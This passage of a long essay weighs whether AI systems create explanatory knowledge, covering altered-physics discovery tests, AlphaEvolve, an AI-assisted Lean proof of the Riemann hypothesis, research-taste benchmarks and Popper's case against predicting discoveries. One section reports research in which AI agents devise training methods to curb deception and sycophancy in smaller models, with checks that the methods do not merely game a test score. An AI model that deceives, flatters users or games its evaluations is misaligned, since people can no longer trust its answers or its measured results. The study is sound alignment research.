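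The Wright brothers fit this description well. Their 1901 glider had much less lift than the published tables predicted. They suspected the tables, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. By the end of 1903 they had flown a powered airplane. The example shows how much someone can gain by choosing which data to collect. A network that only receives a fixed set of records can't make that choice. The example doesn't show that theory can replace learning from data, because the brothers also relied heavily on data, including their observations of birds.

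*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) makes this point mathematically. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at distance 1 from its star. Its motion fits a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but it fits equally well a force that grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring, because the two forces are equal at distance 1. A perfect recording of the orbit, however long, can't show which law is true. But if we release the planet from rest at distance 2, its acceleration under the second law is eight times its acceleration under the first.

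They prove, under some technical assumptions, that a learner, human or machine, can recover the law to any accuracy exactly when the available experiments can distinguish every pair of different laws. A Popperian would recognise the planet released from rest as a crucial test between two conjectures. The result also means Ruth can't assume that more data of the same kind will bring understanding. But the obstacle is the choice of experiments, and engineers can give a machine a laboratory where it can run different ones.

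### Altered physics

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, ran an experiment close to the test Larson's argument requires. They put language models in a simulated room where the models could push, throw and drop balls and boxes, and build their own apparatus. In 14 of the 15 versions of the room, one physical law differed from the real one. In one of these, two balls rose into the air when they were close together. The researchers gave the models no task and did not tell them that anything was unusual. A model's report counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly and supported it with experiments.

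OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 7 of 42 runs (16.7%), while eleven other models never succeeded. In one room, a constant force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw paused the force for a while. GPT-6-Astra was planning a collision test when the red ball started to move by itself. The model postponed the test, measured the delay, and checked whether pushing a different ball had the same effect. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded nearly the same event but continued with its original plan.

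In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls had swapped colours or each had flipped to the other colour. GPT-6-Astra tested this by colliding two red balls, which would stay red if balls swap and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. A philosopher who saw a student do this would readily call it conjecture and criticism.

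GPT-6-Astra's experiments supported its claims in 97.6% of runs, but it usually stopped at a partial finding, such as that two particular balls attract each other, without working out how the force depends on distance. Allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because it stopped after about 40 either way. When the researchers told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%, though with so few runs the improvement could be partly luck. When it couldn't build apparatus, its success rate was only 4.8%.

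Claude Opus 5 identified the law as often as GPT-6-Astra made a discovery, but its reports never passed the check on evidence. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured reports written in a style similar to its own. Even so, the result counts against the view that a system trained on data lacks this ability entirely, because GPT-6-Astra sometimes noticed an anomaly, guessed a cause and chose an experiment that could have proved the guess wrong. The laws were new to GPT-6-Astra, but the designers of the rooms already knew them.

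## Have AI systems created explanatory knowledge?

An unsolved problem would be a harder test than altered physics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised the problem of quantum gravity with Deutsch in Berlin on 24 September 2025. Physicists have two excellent theories, general relativity for gravity and quantum theory for nearly everything else, but they conflict in extreme places such as the centre of a black hole. A theory of quantum gravity would resolve the conflict. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to suppose that a future GPT-8 had found such a theory and "could tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem.

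Deutsch agreed that passing Altman's test would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He could still deny that AGI can be tested like ordinary software, because Altman's test has no list of right answers and needs people who can judge both a new theory and the account of how it came about. That account matters to Deutsch because we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", as The Decoder quotes him. Human thinking, he said, is primarily about choosing motivations. A program that only turns prompts into output gets its motivation from someone else.

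Einstein's work on gravity, which had come up in the conversation, shows what such a story might contain. Newton's instantaneous force conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, and he chose to work on the conflict though nobody had assigned it to him. In 1907 he noticed that a person in free fall feels no weight, and guessed that gravity and acceleration were closely related. By 1913 he had equations, but they accounted for less than half of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and he kept them for two more years before he found the right ones. Someone who saw only the final equations could not tell whether he had worked them out or copied them. The story shows that he chose a problem, guessed at answers, criticised the guesses, and explained why the last one worked.

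A language model can write a convincing account of work it never did, so a careful judge would also ask for records of the work. AI systems have done much better at some of the four things than at others.

### Guessing and testing automatically

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, makes guesses and tests them on a large scale. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best earlier candidates into a prompt, a language model proposes changes to them, and the evaluator scores the results. AlphaEvolve stores the good ones for use in later prompts, along with some that score lower but work differently, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

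One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

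AlphaEvolve does the middle two steps of Popper's four-part scheme, guessing and eliminating errors. Its guesses are also better than evolution's blind mutations, because its language model has learned from a great deal of human code. A Popperian who counts mutation and natural selection as conjecture and criticism therefore has little reason not to count AlphaEvolve's process as well.

But the engineer supplies the problem, and the process doesn't lead to a new one. Suppose she scores bridge designs with a simulator that leaves out the wind. A human designer might tell her that the test is wrong, but AlphaEvolve would go on submitting bridges that could collapse in a gale, because the score is the only criticism it gets. Deutsch's complaint about fixed objectives seems right here. AlphaEvolve also didn't provide an explanation. Anyone can confirm by algebra that its 48 multiplications always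 give the right answer, but the list of steps doesn't show why one fewer than Strassen's 49 is enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics the evaluator can be almost perfect. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the hypothesis had become so central that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume it.

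On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that "working with Claude", the company's AI, he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his description of how they divided the work, in which Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, points out that Anthropic has not released the full logs, so outsiders don't know how many strategies failed or who thought of the ones that worked, which is the history Deutsch would want.

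The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

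They first checked that the statement was the right one. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have reworded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people then compiled all 175,187 modules of the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers have been proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. One of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

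So in this case a computer can do all of Einstein's third activity, criticising the guesses, at least for errors of logic. Neuroskeptic suggests that this also helped with finding the proof. Someone working in Lean can try any approach, keep the small results that pass, and build on them. Each accepted step is something like a click in the earlier comparison with a combination lock. The comparison isn't exact, because a true result may be useless, and somebody or something still has to judge which results lead towards the goal.

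A Popperian can point out that everyone knew in advance what a proof of the hypothesis would have to establish, whereas someone looking for an explanation of dark matter has no such target to check guesses against. This is a real difference, but it doesn't make a proof easy to find. Nobody could produce 17 million correct lines by trying symbols at random. Claude was evidently finding very good guesses, and Deutsch and his early readers had both considered finding them the hard part.

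### Hundreds of other problems

One proof might owe a lot to an unusually good human partner, but the wider record makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

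Many of these results came from a general-purpose OpenAI model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the batch OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours with the computing power available to an ordinary subscriber.

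Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which is evidence against the sceptics' reasonable theory that AI is mainly good at finding them. A fast enough search might find a single exception that refutes a conjecture about every whole number without explaining why the exception exists, whereas a proof that covers infinitely many cases needs an argument. djbinder found a similar share among the top 300 problems, where counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than the quarter among results people had produced over the past decade.

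Counterexamples can contain ideas too. In 1946, Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample in May 2026. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique behind it to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The technique has at least some of what Deutsch calls reach, since it worked on a second problem.

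The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, the study of systems that change over time. Sauer and two colleagues had already used it in a pair of papers, and both papers also appear in the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned.

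Either side could quote Sauer. A person invented the trick, and the model had presumably learned it from human papers, but nobody, including Sauer, had seen that it would solve those two problems. Human mathematicians also work mostly by finding new uses for old methods, and Newton built on Kepler's ellipses. A Popperian who says the model was only recombining ideas needs a way to distinguish this from what people do, preferably one that doesn't depend on knowing whether a person or a model did the work.

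### Choosing a problem

People chose nearly all of the problems. Riemann posed his in 1859, and OpenAI selected the 4,000. Even compiling a list of open questions takes judgement. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected the problems Erdős left behind. Erdős had stated some of them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before a person or a machine could solve it.

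*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This fits Deutsch's view fairly well, since the models were weaker at finding a question than at working on one they already had.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people in the same areas went on to write in 2026. The AI systems fell well short of the human researchers, but their main weakness was in turning a direction into a concrete approach rather than in finding one. The two studies cover different fields and use different standards, so neither is enough to conclude that AI is bad at one particular part of research.

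Comparing proposals with what people did next could also be unfair to original ideas. Anaxagoras's guess about the stars would have scored badly against what other Greeks were working on. *IdeaTaste* addresses this by having experts review the proposals without knowing which came from an AI. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than neglected opportunities. But the experts belong to the same community that wrote the human papers, and a good idea that was very strange might not have impressed them either.

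GPT-6-Astra chose what to investigate in the rooms with altered physics, but the designers had put something odd in nearly every room for it to find. Picking out quantum gravity as a problem, or noticing a problem that nobody has yet put into words, is much harder.

### Judging ideas without a proof checker

No equivalent of Lean exists for deciding which of several research ideas deserves a year of work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could make this choice for AI safety research. Claude wrote proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

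The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected by chance. A score of 60% is about 55 pairs out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in 25, so one model among many could reach it by luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Models therefore don't seem to get better at this task as they get better at mathematics, even when they can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

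It is less clear what the task measures. The researchers' estimated agreement before discussion was only 53%, which suggests that even experienced people have trouble judging proposals on their own, and the models had no one to discuss them with. The proposal the researchers preferred counted as the right answer in each pair, because nobody carried out the projects to see which would have worked. A model that scores 60% therefore disagrees with the experts on 40% of pairs, which could mean that its judgement is worse than theirs or, in some cases, better. Worse judgement seems much more likely, because in the pairs that remained the experts had strong preferences and mostly agreed.

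### Experiments on other AI systems

Carrying out research is a better test than guessing what experts will like. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in smaller language models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, measured the result and tried again.

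The researchers also asked 28 experienced people to spend up to eight hours each developing methods for the same purpose. The agents' best methods did better than theirs. Starting the agents off with the human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

No logical rule guarantees that a training method works. An agent could find one that only raises the score on a particular set of questions. To check for this, the researchers tried the best methods on a test that the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked. In Popper's terms, the agents' guesses survived attempts to refute them that could easily have succeeded.

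This is good evidence of guessing and testing in an empirical science. It is weaker evidence of explanation, because one can find a training method that reduces deception without knowing why it works, as Edison did with his filament. Chen and colleagues also chose these failures because public tests for them already existed, whereas in many sciences most of the difficulty is in working out what to measure.

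*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to testing how well models understand their own experiments. It gives a model a fixed problem in AI development, such as choosing what text to train on, and measures how well it designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better than a group of 24 experts from leading companies, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of its lead is uncertain. To do this well repeatedly, a model has to work out what an unexpected result means for the next experiment, which is at least a modest kind of explaining. People supplied the problem, as in nearly every other success so far.

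### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

Two days after the announcement, KIberblick said that nobody had yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers who certified it were confident that it was correct, but said they looked forward to other mathematicians explaining its new ideas. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) say that a proof nobody can follow lacks something essential.

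De Toffoli and Duede argue that for most of history, people could not prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. They could then pass those ideas on for others to use in their own work. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone, because they could in principle check it themselves. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defence is that someone could fill in every step to produce a formal proof that a machine can check. This defence made formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think that large numbers of machine-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal, and that mathematicians want proofs they can share and understand.

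Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They needed a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many still wish that somebody would explain it. It seems sensible to say that Riemann, too, is proved but that people don't yet have an explanation of why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede's narrower use of "proof" has the awkward consequence that if mathematicians come to understand the argument next year, the same code would become a proof.

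That may happen fairly soon. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November, that has also passed computer checks. It is less than one two-hundredth the length of the first. A person would still need a long time to read it, but people have managed arguments of comparable length.

Other AI results are short enough to read and still hard to follow. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". In *The Mathocalypse*, however, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the clever new ideas in all 372 papers, they will be able to do all sorts of new things with them.

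If Aaronson is right, the papers already contain ideas that people haven't grasped. This is possible. Gregor Mendel published the basic rules of heredity in 1866, and his paper contained an explanation even though hardly anyone saw their importance until 1900. But Mendel himself understood it, and whether Claude understands its proof in a similar way is part of the dispute. De Toffoli and Duede require that *people* understand a proof, which doesn't settle whether Claude does. Their requirement concerns the purpose of mathematics, and a machine might create explanations that people have no use for.

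In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine aliens landing on Earth with answers to all our scientific questions. People would still have to learn what the aliens knew, perhaps over generations. That is a good reason to keep training scientists, but it doesn't show that the aliens lacked knowledge.

### Moving the standard

Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of real creativity because no AI had ever thought of a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) complains that people have never changed their standards for AI so frantically. He expects the same colleague to one day dismiss building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun as a simple engineering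 project.

Häggström also objects that a question becomes as prestigious as Riemann's only after mathematicians have worked on it for years. The best models have been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year, so none of their questions could have become that prestigious yet, however good they were. He also thinks his colleague was equating creativity with whatever appealed to his own taste.

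He is right about that test. A fairer one would measure whether people start working on questions that AI systems pose, and it could give an answer within a year or two. *IdeaTaste* is an early attempt at something like it, and so far the results don't favour the AI systems. The accusation of moving the goalposts also fits some critics better than others. Deutsch hasn't moved his standard much. He was already asking for new explanations in 2012, and in 2025, a year before the proof, he and Altman were discussing why a model might pick one problem over another. But he never made his standard precise enough for anyone to tell how close a system had come to meeting it.

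### Which results would have counted against Popper?

Velthoven and Marcus wrote in 2024 that AI can't produce new explanations by itself. They didn't name a result that would refute this claim, which is strange for followers of Popper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more careful. Early in 2026 he wrote that AI systems had not yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way", and by October he thought AI's results in mathematics had largely changed this.

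A Popperian who had tried to be equally definite in 2024 might have predicted that no system trained towards a fixed objective would prove a famous conjecture using ideas new to experts. The results of October and November 2026 would have refuted her. She might have predicted that no such system would produce a method that people could apply to a different problem, and the counterexample of May 2026 would have refuted that. She might also have predicted that no such system would notice something odd, guess at a cause and choose an experiment that could prove the guess wrong, but GPT-6-Astra sometimes did that in the altered rooms.

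Other predictions would have held up. She could have said that no AI would find an important problem people had overlooked and convince them it mattered, or that no AI would come up with a new explanation of something in nature as good as explaining the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. I know of no clear case of an AI doing either by December 2026.

Deutsch published none of these predictions, so the evidence doesn't strictly refute him. He can still say that people posed the problems, that Lean or a benchmark defined success in advance, and that nobody has yet heard the kind of story he and Altman discussed. The laboratories could help with the last point by releasing more of their models' work, since OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results.

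Two other replies have become harder to defend. Deutsch said of the trading program that the credit belongs to whoever thought of how to search, but OpenAI's engineers plainly did not think of Sauer's trick, let alone of using it on two unrelated problems. Deutsch also holds that the ability to explain is all or nothing. Yet current systems make excellent guesses in mathematics and run useful experiments, while they judge research proposals at about chance level and have yet to find a great problem of their own. The ability therefore seems to have several parts, some of which AI systems have acquired before others.

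Ruth can take this as a sign that the rest will follow. Tomas can answer that choosing problems may be the part that needs a new idea, and that he never counted the other parts as creating knowledge. They could at least agree on what evidence to look for. If AI systems learn to choose good problems through more training of the kind they already get, the building claim is false. If the systems still can't after several more years and with far more computing power, Tomas will have much better evidence than he has now.

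## Can anyone predict what will be discovered, or when?

Ruth might ask Tomas how many more years he wants to wait. He would answer that nobody can know, because choosing good problems may depend on an idea nobody has had yet, and people can't predict their own future ideas. He gets this argument from Popper, who used it against Marx.

### Popper's five steps

Popper used the word "historicism" for theories that claim to predict the course of history from laws or patterns in the past. He had worked out most of his criticisms by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he announced that he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons". McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the refutation in five steps, which are roughly these:

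1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can't be a theoretical history that works like theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible, and historicism collapses.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. The population has since grown from about a billion to more than eight billion, and most people now eat better than people did in his day. Malthus could not have allowed for artificial fertiliser or modern varieties of wheat, because nobody had thought of them yet.

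As *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains, Popper claimed only that nobody can predict historical developments so far as new knowledge may influence them. An economist can still predict what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. A 1959 review, *Historical Laws*, complained that Popper had put "historicism" together selectively in order to link it to totalitarianism. But his argument doesn't depend on who the historicists were. If it is sound, it applies to any forecast of an event that depends on discoveries, and AGI may well be such an event.

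The first step of Popper's argument, that the growth of knowledge influences history, must be true of the future as well as the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this extremely likely, since all the evidence suggests that knowledge is affecting history more and more. That expectation is sensible, but it is a prediction about the course of history, based at least partly on a long-running trend. Popper's refutation of historicism therefore depends on a mild form of historicism, and his reasons are not strictly logical.

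### Can a predictor predict itself?

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Popper thought this step was convincing as it stood, because if knowledge grows, we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. Anyone who had described in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would have invented it. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had a longer one. It appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982 and was meant to show that "no scientific predictor", human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

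Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday, and on Monday we ask it what the answer will be. If it can find the answer on Monday by a shortcut, the answer is no longer a future result. If it has no shortcut, we have to wait until Friday. The problem is worse if the prediction can affect the outcome. For example, a program that predicts whether it is about to print "yes" or "no", and then prints the other one, will always be wrong.

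Someone else may be able to predict what a person will discover, though. A faster computer could finish the same calculation sooner. A geometry teacher can predict that a pupil playing with right-angled triangles will discover Pythagoras's theorem before the end of the lesson, because the teacher already knows it. As far as we know, nobody outside humanity already knows what we will discover, so Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

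The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He also agreed with Popper that a tiny difference in starting conditions can make an enormous difference later, so nobody can say how accurately we would need to know the present. But neither point rules out roughly correct predictions. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can say that July will be warmer than January. Ruth doesn't claim to be certain about AGI, and a proof that certainty is impossible doesn't rule out a forecast made with 70% confidence.

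Deutsch wouldn't accept her 70% either. He told Walker that people can know a probability if they have a good explanation of the process behind it. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. They can't do this for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy, because nobody knows enough about them. For the same reason, he rejected the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ruth could reply that people often have to act on weaker grounds than a theory of asteroids. This takes them back to their disagreement about induction, which Popper's proof can't settle.

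David Gordon makes a different objection in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. He thinks the second step is true only because Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later but don't know now. This definition implies that nobody has such knowledge now, but not that anyone ever will. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

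Gordon expects many more surprising discoveries, since there have been so many already. He objects only to treating this expectation as a conclusion of logic. He adds that even if nobody can know *all* the important future developments, somebody might know one of them, for example that capitalism is doomed. He says there is an obvious Popperian reply, and leaves his readers to work out what it is and why it fails. Presumably the reply is that an unforeseen discovery could always save capitalism. That is true, but it doesn't show that such a discovery will be made.

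### Energy in 1900

Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people would produce energy in the twentieth century. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. To predict nuclear energy, the forecaster would have needed knowledge that didn't exist yet.

Suppose someone had magically told him that nuclear power was coming. He might then have predicted that people would soon burn much less coal and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. This would have been wrong too, because an environmental movement turned people against nuclear power, and he could not have known that it would. Knowing one thing about the future would not have helped him much, because the result also depended on other ideas that people had later.

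Popper distinguished conditional predictions, such as "if the government cuts this tax, spending will rise", from unconditional prophecies, such as "there will be a revolution". Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict unconditionally that there will be a total eclipse of the sun on 2 August 2027, but only because the solar system is, as Popper put it, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Very few systems are like that, and a modern society isn't one of them.

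He also complained that historicists confuse trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular period and may stop when conditions change. Popper didn't deny that trends can be useful, but he thought they needed explaining. djbinder's count of solved mathematics problems is a recent example. Anyone who extended the slow pace of earlier decades into 2026 would have been badly wrong, because AI changed the conditions. This example may support Ruth's case, but her own chart also shows a trend.

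Deutsch calls a prediction legitimate if it follows from a good explanation, and otherwise calls it prophecy. He argues that people might one day learn how to move Mars and decide to do it, so astronomers' predictions of its orbit are correct only if nobody does. Astronomers can reasonably assume that nobody will, because we have good reason to think that moving a planet would require an extreme change in human affairs. Predicting the atmosphere while ignoring people would be much less reasonable, since people are already changing it.

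Nearly every prediction assumes that nobody will learn something that upsets it. This assumption is very safe for predictions about Mars over the next century, but it was a terrible one for predictions made in 1900 about energy. Popper's logic applies equally to both, so we can tell which assumption is safe only from what we know about planets and power stations.

### Four predictions about the atom

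Someone in 1900 could have tried to predict several different things about nuclear energy, and Popper's argument doesn't affect them all in the same way.

| Prediction | What it predicts | Does Popper's logical point rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| How to start a chain reaction in uranium | The content of the discovery | Yes, because anyone who could describe it fully would already have discovered it |
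| People will find some way to get useful power from atoms | That there will be a solution | No |
| They will find it before 1950 | Roughly when | No, though the forecaster still needs a reason for the date |
| If they find it, a ship will be able to sail for years without refuelling | What follows from it | No, because the prediction is conditional |

People can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery. Deutsch admires a passage in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, which appeared around 1870, when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne argued that there must be, because icebergs break off glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs in the south than in the north. He was right about the land. Adams and Leverrier predicted the discovery of Neptune in much the same way. In both cases people used an existing theory to work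 out what an explorer or an astronomer would find, but nobody could have used that theory to work out the next one.

People can also anticipate some discoveries, but only in outline. Gordon mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century expected television without knowing how to build it. By contrast, nobody in 1200 could have thought the internet unlikely, because nobody could have conceived of it. AGI is more like television, in that people have been able to describe what it would do since at least Turing's time, but they disagree about how much of the method is missing.

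A person can also know that somebody will find a solution without knowing what it is. If F(x) means that somebody will find x, and K means "we now know that", then

K(there is an x such that F(x))

doesn't imply

there is an x such that K(F(x))

In the same way, we can know that someone will win a raffle without knowing who. The contradiction Popper describes arises only if we claim to know the solution in full. If we claim only that there will be one, we need some other reason to believe it, and we can be wrong. For over two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with an unmarked ruler and compass, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one.

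Deutsch's argument that a computer can do whatever a brain does is part of the reason to think AGI is possible, but knowing that something is possible doesn't tell us when it will happen. Walker asked him about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* that seems to predict that people will achieve immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch couldn't remember the wording, but said that if he had written that people would solve the problem "within X years", it was a prophecy and he shouldn't have put it that way. He could defend only the claim that no known law of physics limits the human lifespan.

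### When can people predict a date?

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns how to release the energy of atoms in 1933. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking moonshine. The speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in the newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

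Wells had taken the general idea from scientists, but he had no way of working out the year, so his date was a lucky guess. Popper denied only that people can predict discoveries by *rational or scientific* methods, so a lucky guess doesn't contradict him. Rutherford's mistake is more interesting, because he probably knew more about atomic nuclei than anyone alive. He knew that the methods of 1933 used far more energy than they released, but he could not have foreseen the idea that Szilard was about to have.

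Giving a date was much easier once people had the main idea. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and physicists soon explained what had happened. In the summer of 1941 a committee of British scientists estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The Americans tested one in July 1945, about a year and a half later, which is quite a good estimate for a weapon that nobody had ever built. The committee had to estimate how long it would take to separate enough uranium, which was mostly a matter of factories and money, and didn't have to predict a new theory of the atom.

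Deutsch is fond of one prediction that gave an approximate date for a change in a whole society. In *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, Andrei Amalrik expected the country to collapse around that year, and people attacked him as arrogant. Deutsch told Walker that the book gave good explanatory arguments and was only about five years out. It was seven years out if measured to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, which is still impressive.

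Amalrik's prediction about the Soviet Union is a little awkward for Deutsch, who says that if a dynamic society like ours survives, its future is "opaque". Deutsch could answer that the Soviet Union was more like the static societies of the past, which went on in the same way until something destroyed them. Amalrik needed to see only that it could not fix its problems, whereas someone forecasting AGI usually has to expect that people will solve a problem.

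Ruth thinks AGI is now roughly where the atomic bomb was in 1941. In her view, people have the main idea, which is to train large networks on a great deal of data, and now mostly need computing power, money and ordinary engineering. Tomas thinks AGI is more like nuclear power in 1900. Ruth can reasonably estimate a rough date for AGI if she is right, but not if Tomas is. Neither of them can use Popper's argument to decide which comparison is correct.

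The consequences of a discovery can be easier to predict than the discovery itself. By the 1940s physicists could calculate that splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release about as much energy as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal. The effect on the world's use of coal was much harder to foresee, because it depended on what people came to think about nuclear power. Similarly, if AGI is a program, people will be able to copy it like any other program. But what the copies will want or invent depends on ideas they haven't had yet, so confident forecasts about that deserve much less trust.

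### Popper against "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. It describes how companies might automate AI research and build superintelligence by about the end of 2027. Its dates come largely from extending trends in what AI systems can do.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer used Popper's argument against the scenario. He had believed for about a decade that AI was the greatest threat to humanity, but changed his mind after reading Deutsch. He argued that the scenario was prophecy, however much mathematics it contained, because it forecast the growth of knowledge, which he thought was impossible in principle. He also thought that admitting the timeline might be wrong didn't help the forecasters, because they would still be assuming that AGI is on its way.

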